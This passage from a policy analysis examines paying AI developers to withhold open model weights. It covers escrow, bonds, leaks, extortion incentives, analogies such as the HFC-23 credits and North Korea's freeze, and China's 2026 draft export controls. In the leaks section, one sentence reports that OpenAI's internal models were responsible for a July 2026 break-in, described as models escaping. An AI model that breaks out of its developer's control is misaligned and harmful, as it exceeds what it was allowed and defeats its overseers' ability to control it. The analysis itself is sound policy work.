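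### Ecuador's oil

In 2010, Ecuador offered a bargain of this kind, promising to leave the oil under part of Yasuní National Park in the ground if others paid at least half the revenue it would forgo. The United Nations Development Programme ran the fund that collected the payments. Its *2012 Annual Report of the Ecuador Yasuní ITT Trust Fund* (2013) values the oil at $7.2 billion, at 2007 prices, and gives a fundraising target of $3.6 billion by 2023. By August 2012, contributors had deposited $5.45 million and firmly committed another $61 million.

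Watts (2013) reported in the Guardian that President Rafael Correa abandoned the plan in August 2013, when the fund had received only $13 million, and blamed the lack of foreign support. This fits Harstad's account fairly well, since foreign governments had paid almost nothing for three years of conservation.

Martin and Scholz (2014), in *Toward a revolutionary path*, point to Correa's public pursuit of a "Plan B", which was to drill. In Harstad's model, a believable threat to drill should make buyers hurry. But contributors could also have taken Plan B as a sign that Ecuador would drill after they had paid. A laboratory that advertises its launch date while negotiating would run the same risk.

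### Escrow, bonds and refunds

Norway's forest agreement with Indonesia shows the danger of being paid afterwards. In 2020, Norway announced that it would contribute $56 million for Indonesia's success in reducing deforestation in 2016 and 2017. An international organisation had verified that Indonesia cut carbon dioxide emissions by 11.2 million tonnes (The Jakarta Post, *REDD in partnership has greater reach*, 2021). In September 2021, Indonesia ended the agreement because the money had not arrived (Reuters, *Indonesia ends deforestation pact with Norway, citing non-payment*, 2021). It used a clause that let either side leave at any time.

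Mongabay's *Indonesia terminates agreement with Norway on 1b REDD scheme* (2021) reports that Norway said the two governments were still discussing the legal terms for transferring the money to a new Indonesian environment fund, and that the talks were going well. The two governments signed a new agreement a year later, and Norway paid.

An escrow account could prevent such a delay if the parties settled the legal terms first. In the example with a falling G, the payers would deposit $300 million with a neutral bank. The bank would pay out $150 million after six months, $75 million after a year and so on, and return the rest to the payers if the laboratory published. The laboratory would no longer depend on the payers' goodwill, although the payers' government might still order the bank to freeze the account. Escrow works less well for access to a closed model, because the provider can cut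 off that access.

The laboratory can receive some of its money before the end. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025), a theoretical paper on contracts, finds that a principal can start paying an agent early as long as a large enough deposit stays on hold until the end. The deposit must at least equal the pay the agent built up in the first stage.

The laboratory could also put up a bond of its own money, which it would forfeit if it published the weights. With a bond of $150 million, the payers could pay $150 million on signing and the other $150 million six months later. At both dates, the bond and the remaining payments together would equal G. The bank could then return the bond in stages as G fell. A bond changes when the payers pay but not the total, because the laboratory still won't sign for less than $300 million. The bond is also large for a loss-making company, so its government might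 have to provide it.

Under a refund clause, the payers pay the laboratory at the start, and the laboratory returns the money if it publishes the weights. If G stays at $300 million, the laboratory can invest a $300 million advance and earn $30 million a year for as long as it withholds the weights, the same income as in the second example. If G halves every six months, the refund can halve too.

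Under UNDP's *Standard Administrative Arrangement (SAA) for the Ecuador Yasuni ITT Trust Fund*, contributors received certificates that paid no interest, and Ecuador promised to repay their face value if it began looking for oil in the protected fields. After the plan collapsed, the main part of the fund returned $8.62 million of the $10.58 million it had received by the end of 2014, according to UNDP's *Ecuador Yasuni Capital Window*. The money was available because none of it had yet gone to projects. If the fund had built power stations, as intended, contributors would have had to rely mainly on Ecuador's treasury for repayment. A laboratory that had spent its advance on chips and salaries might likewise have little to return.

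Giving the laboratory shares in a closed developer is an expensive way to deter a release. If a release cut the share price by 3 per cent, as supposed earlier, the laboratory would need to hold $10 billion of shares to lose $300 million. A contract that made it forfeit its shares if it published the weights could impose the same loss with only $300 million of shares. The laboratory could sell half of them after six months, when G had halved, but it would have to hold the rest.

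### Paying for delay

All these arrangements become simpler if the payers ask only for a delay. The laboratory withholds the weights for an agreed time and may then publish them, so the payers owe only the fall in G over that time. They don't have to keep a promise forever, and countries that want open models still get them somewhat later.

The table sets the price of each delay, for a G of $300 million that halves every six months, against the chance that a defender with early access puts protection in place in time. The chances come from the formula and baseline values in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

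| Length of the delay | Payment, ignoring interest | Chance that a typical selected defender finishes in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 months | $62m | 32% |
| 6 months | $150m | 60% |
| 12 months | $225m | 70% |
| Permanent | $300m | 72% |

The last $75 million gives these defenders almost no benefit, because by then sophisticated attackers have usually found a substitute or the defenders have finished. Paying for permanent restraint may still be worthwhile to protect against opportunistic attackers, who might never get the model unless its weights are released.

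The calculation assumes that the laboratory keeps to the timetable. To make this likely, the payers would have to follow the payment rule here too. For a six-month delay, they could pay the whole $150 million on the last day, or hold it in escrow until then. They would also be trusting the selected defenders not to leak the model, a risk the paper leaves out.

### Leaks and staged thefts

Somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. If a laboratory were paid not to release its weights and they leaked in this way, the parties would have to decide whether the laboratory had broken its promise.

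The simplest contract would stop the payments if the weights became public, whoever was to blame. Nobody would have to prove fault, and the laboratory would have a strong reason to guard its computers. But the payer would have to pay more to compensate the laboratory for the risk of theft. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of theft every six months, and a theft would leave the laboratory with neither the payments nor any gain from release. In the example with a falling G, the first payment would have to rise from $150 million to $183 million, and the later ones by the same 22 per cent.

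If the contract instead excuses thefts, the laboratory can stage one. It would gain less this way than from an open release, because it couldn't advertise the model or take credit for it. Suppose it would still gain 40 per cent of G, or $120 million at the start. With $300 million in payments still to come, it would be deterred only if it expected at least a 40 per cent chance of being caught.

Those odds might be hard to achieve, because most of the evidence would be on the laboratory's own machines. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself revealed that its models were responsible for the July 2026 break-in, days after Hugging Face announced it. A laboratory with $300 million at stake would be less likely to volunteer such information.

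The contract could put the burden of proof on the laboratory by stopping payments after a leak and resuming them only if the laboratory showed it had met agreed security standards and gave investigators its access logs. Paying an innocent laboratory something would still be reasonable, although nothing could restore what the payers had lost. The payers could also spend part of the money on guarding the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds up the rates at which attackers might get a model by different routes. If the rate were 0.2 a year for theft from this laboratory and 0.8 for all other routes together, preventing the theft would raise the attackers' average wait from 12 months to 15.

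### Checking compliance

Payers can watch for an open release by testing new models as they appear on Hugging Face and similar sites. To help them identify its model, the laboratory could register a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights file, when it signs the agreement. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, but a published file with the same hash is certainly the same model.

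Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so a dishonest laboratory would alter the weights slightly before publishing them. An arbitrator would then have to compare the published weights with the originals, preferably inside the laboratory so that no other copy leaves it. The laboratory can also hide a different mark in each copy it shares with researchers or customers. After an employee of an early customer leaked a Mistral model in January 2024, Mistral's chief executive said the copy carried a watermark.

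Private transfers are much harder to detect than a public release. The laboratory might give the weights to a friendly company or government, or let another developer train an open model on its model's answers. Inspectors could check who has copied the files and which customers have bought unusually many answers, but a Chinese laboratory would be reluctant to show Americans such records. The contract could therefore pay for the two promises separately, with most of the money depending on whether the weights are publicly released and a smaller sum on the inspections.

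## Would paying invite extortion?

Even if a developer honors its contract, the payment may change how other developers behave. Some that never meant to publish may claim they were about to. Economists call this adverse selection, because the offer appeals most to those who give up least by accepting it. Others may build a model only to be paid for withholding it. This is moral hazard, in which a payment encourages the conduct the payer wants to prevent. A developer that has already taken the money may also make new demands.

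Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If payers deal only with developers that have published weights before, they will hear fewer false claims, but every other developer will have a reason to publish some too.

### Newcomers

Suppose it costs a developer 50 to build a model good enough to make a credible threat, and payers give 100 to anyone who withholds one. Each newcomer makes a profit of 50, so more will come. If the payers have 1,000 to spend and serve whoever asks first, ten newcomers collect 100 each, after spending a total of 500 on models they wouldn't otherwise have built. If the payers instead divide the 1,000 equally among all claimants, newcomers will keep arriving until each share has fallen to 50. By then, twenty newcomers will have spent a total of 1,000 on such models.

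A fixed list of eligible developers would stop this earlier, but the payers may find it hard to keep to the list. If an eleventh developer publishes an equally capable model, the 1,000 the payers spent on the other ten buys almost nothing.

Economists have argued about this since the 1960s, after Ronald Coase's work led them to ask when people harmed by a business could pay it to stop. Medema (2016), a historian of economics, reports that Stanislaw Wellisz objected in 1964 that people could threaten to start harmful businesses just to be paid not to. Medema (2014), in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’*, finds that economists' conclusions depended on the assumptions in their models. For AI weights, the most important assumption is probably how much it would cost a newcomer to develop a model whose release would be a credible threat.

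### Cheaper threats

A newcomer can avoid training a model from scratch by fine-tuning an open model, which means training it a little further, or by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere did both when they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 problems with worked answers from Google's Gemini. The resulting model, s1, beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $17 at $2.50 an hour per chip, excluding failed experiments and what Alibaba had spent on Qwen. If a threat cost 5 instead of 50, the equally shared fund would attract 200 claimants instead of 20.

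Most such models wouldn't be worth paying for, though. Anyone could already download Qwen, so withholding s1 would have protected almost nobody. Payers could refuse to pay for any model no more dangerous than the best public one. If the leading developers kept their new weights closed, newcomers would have to start from increasingly outdated open models, and fewer of their models would qualify for payment. Distillation would still help newcomers, because they could train on the latest closed models' answers. A payer that offered API access as an inducement would give developers those answers, so it would have to watch for suspiciously heavy use.

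Paying only for models that pass a test of danger also creates a moral hazard, because a developer whose model fell just short could train it on hacking exercises until it qualified.

### Credits for destroying HFC-23

Payments for destroying a waste gas led some factories to do something similar. Making the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produces some HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), factories in developing countries could burn the HFC-23 and sell credits to polluters in richer countries. Each tonne burned earned 11,700 credits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that 19 projects received 540 million credits between 2006 and 2015.

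The equipment to burn the gas cost about $13.6 million per plant, so equipping 19 plants would have cost roughly $260 million. The credits would have been worth €3.4 billion even at €6.30 each, a record low when Meng reported it in *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas*. The European Commission calculated that the credits brought in as much as 78 times a project's costs, according to EUbusiness' *Emissions Trading* (2010).

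*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider 2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it. One plant sharply reduced or stopped making HCFC-22 once it reached its credit limit.

Plants could manipulate the limits themselves. For most plants, the CDM set the limit by multiplying the highest yearly output of HCFC-22 in a period ending in 2004 by the lowest share of HFC-23 in that period, or by 3 per cent if that was lower. A plant that made 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with 3 per cent HFC-23 could earn credits for 300 tonnes of HFC-23, or 3.51 million credits a year at 11,700 per tonne. If it made 12,000 tonnes in 2004, its limit would rise to 4.21 million. Managers had time to do this because the scheme became public in 2003.

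Plants in a related scheme in Russia went further. One plant generated SF6, another greenhouse gas, at a rate of 2 per cent before it began claiming credits and 16.9 per cent afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*.

Munnings and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the HFC-23 credits did much harm overall. They studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and compared the credits with what the plants would probably have emitted without the scheme. In their middle forecast, the plants received credits for 5,926 tonnes of reductions that never happened, but also made 5,941 tonnes of uncredited reductions. The uncredited reductions arose because the limits stayed fixed while the plants' emissions would have grown, and destroying the gas was so profitable that the plants joined anyway. The result depends heavily on the forecast,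 and the others range from a net increase of about 8,000 tonnes to a net reduction of 34,000. On the middle forecast, the buyers got roughly the reductions they paid for, but paid far more than the reductions cost.

### What happened when the payments stopped

The European Union was the main buyer of HFC-23 credits, and it banned their use from 2013. One reason given in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) was that the plants' past revenue should be enough to pay for destroying the gas. Xie Fei, an official at China's finance ministry, then told a reporter that if the trading ended, Chinese producers would "stop incinerating the gases". The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, called this a "climate ransom" in its response, *China threat to vent super greenhouse gases in bid to extort billions*.

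Xie told Meng that he had been describing the companies' views, not making a threat. He asked why a company would destroy the gas if nobody paid it to and no law required it to. The campaigners replied that the Chinese government had taken 65 per cent of the revenue and could easily pay for the incinerators with a fraction of that money.

Xie's remark was partly right as a forecast. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) estimates from air measurements that global emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, then rose to 14,500 in 2014 as the credits ended. It attributes the last part of the rise to new factories and to some old ones switching off their incinerators. China then reported that it had cut its emissions by 98 per cent by 2017, but the measured global total reached a record 15,900 tonnes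 in 2018.

By the end of 2023, every country that reported making HCFC-22 had accepted a duty to destroy its by-product as far as practicable. Yet *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates that emissions of the by-product that year were still 14,200 tonnes, at least 11,400 more than countries' reports could explain. Eastern China emitted about 5,600 tonnes, while China's government reported 900 for the whole country. The panel could not determine the cause of the global gap.

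### Why a refusal to pay may not be believable

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article of the same name, Calel (2011) argues that better limits would not solve the underlying problem. In Calel's model, a company first decides whether to build a polluting plant, and the CDM's board then decides whether to give it credits for cleaning up. The board would prefer that the company never build, and may announce that it won't pay. But once the plant exists, the board can only pay or let the company pollute, so it pays. The company builds the plant because it expects the board to do this.

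The same reasoning applies to the developer that spends 50 on a model. Suppose it would gain only 10 by releasing the weights, and a release would cost the payers 300. If it were sure they would refuse to pay, it wouldn't build the model, because it would lose 40. But once the model exists, the payers would rather give the developer 100 than lose 300, so a developer that expects this payment will build the model.

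Calel thinks repeating the game would not help, since each new company does best by building. This seems too pessimistic if later companies can see that the payers have refused several earlier ones. But earning such a reputation over AI weights would be risky, because each refusal could lead to a release.

### Ecuador's offer

Ecuador's offer to leave the Yasuní oil in the ground also drew accusations of blackmail. REDD-Monitor's *Ecuador plans to drill for oil in the Yasuni National Park* (2013) describes a television interview in which the presenter put this accusation to Ecuador's representative. He replied that Ecuador had said openly since 2007 that it would drill if the plan failed, which REDD-Monitor summarised as "you pay or we drill".

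The German development ministry had supported the plan under an earlier minister, but later told the broadcaster DW, "We don't pay for not drilling for oil." It feared setting a precedent for other countries with oil, gas or gold, and doubted that Ecuador's promise to refund contributors would stop a later government from drilling, according to DW's *Ecuadorian Oil*.

Ecuador had received only 0.37 per cent of its target when it gave up the plan, according to *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013). Four months earlier, Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013) had reported a total 25 times as large, which probably included pledges and other kinds of aid.

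Ecuador differed from a newcomer that builds a model to collect a payment. It had not created the oilfield, it asked for only about half of what the oil was worth, and it did start drilling after the plan failed. The German ministry was reasonable to worry about precedent, but it was mainly worried about the cost of paying many genuine claims. Few countries could have discovered an oilfield just to claim a payment, whereas a company can make a new AI model in months.

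In 2023 Ecuadorians voted to stop the drilling without foreign payment, with 58.95 per cent in favour. The government closed the first of 247 wells a year later, according to Morales (2024), in *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero*. But Amazon Watch's *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) reports that production was continuing in September 2026, so a payer that had relied on the vote would still be waiting for the drilling to end.

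### North Korea's nuclear freeze

In the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle reactors and other facilities that could produce plutonium for bombs. The United States promised to arrange the construction of two reactors less suited to producing it, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was running. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* called the package generous and estimated that the reactors would cost about $4.5 billion, of which South Korea would probably pay half.

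In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that North Korea first denied having admitted this, then acknowledged the programme when officials confronted it with new evidence. The international body in charge of the oil deliveries stopped them in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen facilities and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it said it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

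Critics thought North Korea had taken the money and cheated. It had also made new demands, including one in 2000 for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, which the United States refused to pay. North Korea blamed the collapse on Washington, which it said had given up "its last commitment under the framework", according to Fox News' *North Korea* (2015), a reprint of an Associated Press report from the time. North Korea had some grounds to complain about delays, since the first reactor was due in 2003 but was unlikely to be working before 2008.

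On a more favourable reading, the payment achieved its main purpose. In 1998 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the agreement had frozen North Korea's known nuclear programme. Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* argues that without the freeze, North Korea could have made significant numbers of nuclear weapons and sold plutonium. The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea did not test a bomb until 2006.

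These accounts are largely compatible. North Korea could have kept the freeze on plutonium while cheating with uranium, and the United States could have been slow to deliver. The end of the agreement also shows a weakness of punishing breaches by stopping payments. When the payers cut off the oil over uranium, they gave up their main means of keeping the plutonium frozen. If payers cut off a laboratory for secretly giving its weights to a friendly company, the laboratory would have no further reason to withhold them from the public, so a smaller penalty for the lesser breach might be wiser.

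### Rules about who gets paid

The simplest defence against newcomers is an eligibility date. The CDM admitted only HCFC-22 plants that had operated for at least three years of the period ending in 2004. Munnings and colleagues point out that some critics were therefore wrong to say the scheme rewarded people for building new plants. The ozone treaty's fund similarly refused to pay for equipment that factories installed after 25 July 1995.

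The cutoff date for eligibility should fall before anyone hears about the scheme. If payers announced plans to compensate every laboratory with a record of open release, several laboratories might rush to release weights in order to qualify, and the scheme would cause the releases it was meant to prevent. Even with a well-chosen date, later developers would have no reward for restraint, and one of them could undo the deal by releasing its own weights.

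Using past releases as the baseline would expose most false claims, but a laboratory that had recently decided to close its models for commercial reasons could still collect payments because of its earlier releases. Payers could count only recent releases, but a laboratory would then have to keep releasing weights occasionally to stay eligible.

Payers can also make threats less profitable by paying no more than the release gain, G. The newcomer in the example would gain only 10 by publishing, so a payment of 10 would not cover the 50 it spent on the model. The European Commission made a similar argument for paying only the cost of destroying HFC-23. But a developer that knows the payers would lose 300 if it published will ask for more than 10.

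Funders could also pay every developer that joins an agreement, whether or not it has threatened to publish. Suppose twenty laboratories could release a frontier model and five of them would. Paying 100 to each of those five costs 500, while paying all twenty costs 2,000. For the extra 1,500, funders no longer have to work out who is bluffing, and laboratories that keep their models closed don't see their rivals rewarded for making threats. This approach works better with benefits such as shared safety research, which cost little to extend to more members, than with cash. It also needs a cutoff date for eligibility, or newcomers will build models to join.

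A cap on total spending protects the payers' budget but may not keep laboratories from publishing their weights. If ten laboratories split 1,000 equally and each would gain 80 (its G) by publishing, each is paid 100 and has reason to stay closed. If three more with the same G join, each share falls to about 77, and all thirteen would do better to publish. Without new money, the payers would have to turn some claimants away.

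### Making everyone responsible

Under joint forfeiture, every laboratory would lose its payment if any of them published its weights. The payers could then stop paying for restraint that no longer protected anyone, and each laboratory would have a reason to watch the others and discourage them from publishing.

The laboratories would want more money for taking this risk. Suppose there are ten, and each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing during the year. For any one laboratory, the chance that none of the other nine publishes is 63 per cent, so a promise of 100 at the end of the year is worth 63. To match a G of 80, the payers would have to promise 127. A single laboratory could then cost the other nine up to 1,143 in total by publishing, and might demand money from them not to publish. If the contract also covered releases by outsiders, anyone with a good enough model could make the same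 demand.

Penalties work particularly well against newcomers. A developer that builds a model only for the payment must expect to gain less than 50 by releasing it, because otherwise it would have built the model anyway. If release carried a guaranteed penalty of 50, this developer would lose by releasing, so its threat would not be credible. The payers could then save their money for developers with larger gains, who might release despite the penalty. Combining penalties with payments in this way would be cheaper than payments alone and would give fewer people a reason to invent threats.

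The payers would need some power over the newcomer, such as control of its access to chips or customers. A company with no foreign business, or a group publishing under a false name, might have little to lose. A state might see a penalty as coercion and refuse the accompanying payment. Continuing emissions of HFC-23 suggest that a legal duty is not enough without enforcement.

### When a demand is not extortion

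Compensation is a normal part of international agreements. In a 1911 treaty, the United States and Russia each agreed to give Japan and Canada 15 per cent of the seal skins they took on land, in return for an end to seal hunting in the open sea. Japan and Canada could have gone on hunting, so they gave up something of value. The treaty also banned imports of skins taken at sea, which made it less profitable for newcomers to start hunting there, and the seal herds recovered.

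Lawyers have trouble separating extortion from ordinary bargaining even within one country. Ginsburg and Shechtman, in *Blackmail*, note that an essential employee may lawfully threaten to quit unless the employer raises their wages, even when the employer is especially vulnerable. Publishing weights is lawful in most places, and many developers were doing it long before anyone suggested paying them to stop. A developer that asks for compensation may only be trying to recover what it would lose by withholding its weights.

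Some demands also express a real grievance. According to PBS (2013), President Correa said Ecuador was not asking for charity but for shared responsibility for a problem other countries had helped to cause. Indonesia withheld its virus samples after years of complaints about access to vaccines. A government that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026 could reasonably say that open weights protect it from another order cutting off its access. If American officials called its request for a firm guarantee extortion, they would offend a government whose cooperation they needed and leave its complaint unanswered.

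Paying sincere claimants can still encourage insincere ones. A fund that pays five states with good reasons to release weights may attract a sixth that has none, and officials will find it awkward to tell the sixth they don't believe it. A published rule, such as a cutoff date and a required record of past releases, would let them turn it down without judging its motives.

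## Which holdouts could be outbid?

Meta and Alibaba have both kept some of their strongest models closed, although nobody paid them to. Their reasons indicate roughly what an offer to other developers would have to match, but Meta's case also suggests that a voluntary change of policy may not last.

### Meta and Alibaba

In 2026 Meta, whose Llama models underlie many national AI projects, released the model Muse Spark without its weights. Consensus Drift quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, as saying that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological capabilities crossed the company's "high risk" threshold. Meta may also have had commercial reasons. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2025 that the company was wrestling with whether sharing its largest models would mainly help competitors.

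In August 2026 Meta published the weights of a model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies this model as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model can run on Apple desktop computers, so it could reach many people who could never run Kimi K3. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds in Meta's internal risk framework.

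Wang's phrase "in its current form" had left room for this, although people who download the weights can undo the extra safety training.

While Muse Spark was closed, a payer could perhaps have cheaply bought a two-year promise from Meta not to release weights, because Meta had no immediate plan to release them. By October the promise would presumably have cost more. Even while the model was closed, though, Meta would have asked for more if it already expected to publish, and it knew its plans better than any payer did.

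Alibaba's reasons seem to be commercial. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through an API. According to Chinese press reports from January 2026, Alibaba's technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while its managers cared more about API revenue. Alibaba still releases open-weight models, and Qwen3.8 was among the leading ones in September. It can charge for its best model and still use the others to attract developers to its cloud business.

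Z.ai moved in the opposite direction. Its flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of DeepSeek's R1 persuaded its managers to release the weights. Zixuan Li, its product director, said that a company has to "expand the cake first and then take a bite of it". ByteDance, which already had a huge audience in China, has kept its Doubao models closed.

These cases broadly fit the earlier estimate that the release gain, G, falls as a developer's sales grow. Z.ai is a partial exception because it was still publishing weights after its revenue grew fivefold in a year. Meta doesn't fit well either, because it has never depended on selling access to its models.

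### China's draft export controls

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The companies they consulted included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to a summary by the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), the limits might cover both open and closed models, and officials also considered restricting the funding of AI start-ups. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), published by the Washington think tank FDD, links the talks to Beijing's concern about the models' hacking abilities.

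The officials had not decided anything at that stage. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Despite the talks, Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The table combines the commerce ministry's explanation with information from *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), which summarises an account by Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media channel affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

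| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of data | Export banned |
| AI agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure | Export banned |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Export restricted |
| Agents above a set level of performance | Export restricted |
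| Installing models that contain restricted technology on machines abroad | Can need permission, with easier terms if the Chinese company runs them on its own cloud |
| Open-source releases | Can qualify for automatic licensing |
| Access through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Not covered |

Yuyuan Tantian also gave thresholds for large models: more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability among the top ten in the world. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about a thirtieth of that many operations, so the compute threshold would leave out many useful models. But the ranking could cover a very good model trained with little compute. Uren notes that Kimi K3 came third on one general index in July. A model can also leave the controlled group when newer ones overtake it in the ranking,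 which suits a payer who mainly wants delay.

The draft could raise or lower G. A developer would have to register an open release but would need no permission to sell API access abroad, so staying closed would involve less paperwork. But the draft may share a flaw with the American AI Diffusion Rule. A closed developer might need an ordinary export licence to install its model on a foreign customer's machines, but could get an automatic one by publishing the weights.

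A short wait for permission to release weights need not cost a laboratory much, because it can sell API access in the meantime. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 eleven days before it published the weights. If the Chinese government extended such gaps to two months, defenders would gain some time and the laboratories would not have to give up open release.

### Retreat or management?

On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l'exportation de ses modèles d'IA* whether it meant the end of large Chinese open-source models. Uren had predicted in July that the "golden age" of highly capable open-weight releases was ending, because Beijing would not be comfortable for long with powerful models whose safeguards anyone could remove. The consultancy Trivium China also said Beijing was moving to restrict how far its open models could spread. The thresholds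 support this reading because they cover the kinds of model that foreign payers worry about most.

Chinese officials deny that they are cutting off AI exports. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson calls the revision "a routine part of technology trade management" and says the vast majority of AI technologies will remain freely exportable. *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), from the Chinese business news service 第一财经, relays Yuyuan Tantian's argument that the ministry explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. State media have a reason to reassure foreign customers, so how the government treats actual releases is better evidence.

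So far it has been lenient. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, without waiting for the final catalogue. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some models it had not yet released, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. Moonshot then published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. The consultation closed on 15 November, and there was no public sign of a final catalogue by early December.

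This looks more like management than retreat, but the evidence covers only a few weeks. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying it will keep adjusting the catalogue as technology develops. It is also unclear whether the most capable models will qualify for automatic licences. If they do not, the ministry could stop a frontier release by withholding a licence.

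Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system along these lines. They describe a proposal made in May by Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University. Developers would only have to file basic open models with regulators, while frontier models would face a security assessment and export controls, and the most sensitive technology would generally stay private. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing any weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

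If Beijing adopts a rule like Huang's for its own safety, foreign governments would waste their money by paying for the same restraint. Talk of payment might even lead Beijing to delay the rule until it received an offer. The United States could instead propose that both countries adopt it, perhaps through the dialogue on advanced AI that they set up in September. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the dialogue also includes a channel for communicating about incidents.

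Beijing would give up more under a wider promise that covered every frontier model. Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing supports open weights partly because China is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent as much as the United States. When weights are published, developers everywhere can improve Chinese models, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. More computing power would reduce China's need for outside help, so it's probably the most useful thing Washington could offer.

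It is also one of the largest concessions Washington could make. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, considers what would happen if President Trump let Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud providers. The computing power installed in the United States would peak in 2027 at seven times what Chinese firms could use, then fall to three to five times as much by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production went. In a second scenario, with strict enforcement and no more exports of H200 chips, the 2027 ratio would be twelve. American officials who see that lead as essential would count a computing deal as a very large cost, C, even if the cloud companies profited from it.

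### A commercial laboratory

The easiest holdout to outbid is probably one that publishes weights mainly to make money. MiniMax is a reasonable example. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it earns at most about $155 million a year outside its own apps. If all of that came from its API, its G would be about $35 million a year under the middle assumptions from the earlier worked example.

The payers could offer MiniMax permission to rent more machines on condition that it kept its frontier weights private. If a shortage of computing power is forcing MiniMax to turn customers away, an extra $76 million of API sales, at the higher price of a closed model, would earn it about $35 million in profit. It would spend about $42 million on machines to serve those customers, which would rent roughly 1,900 H100s for a year at $2.50 an hour. The American rule that took effect in November requires a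 licence for more than about 760 H100s, so the condition could be attached to a licence MiniMax would already need.

This would not replace improvements by outside developers. MiniMax also couldn't charge the higher price for long if Moonshot and DeepSeek kept publishing models as good as its own, so the payers would have to offer more or sign up its rivals too.

### A challenger that needs customers

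Z.ai also wants revenue, but Li said that a Chinese company would not get into the American market without openness, because "people just don't accept your API".

The offer would therefore have to include customers. A European or American cloud company could run Z.ai's closed model in its own data centres, so users would not have to send data to China. Governments could help by reviewing the model's security and allowing public bodies to buy it. If G is at its high estimate of $168 million a year and Z.ai's gross margin is 50 per cent, the company would need $336 million of new sales a year. That is more than its annualised revenue for the first half of 2026, so a few pilot projects would not be enough.

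American policy is moving the other way. In July Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said sanctions were "on the table" for Chinese companies that Washington accuses of copying American models. It would be hard to persuade Congress to back an offer to promote Z.ai's products, and Z.ai might reasonably doubt that the next administration would honour it.

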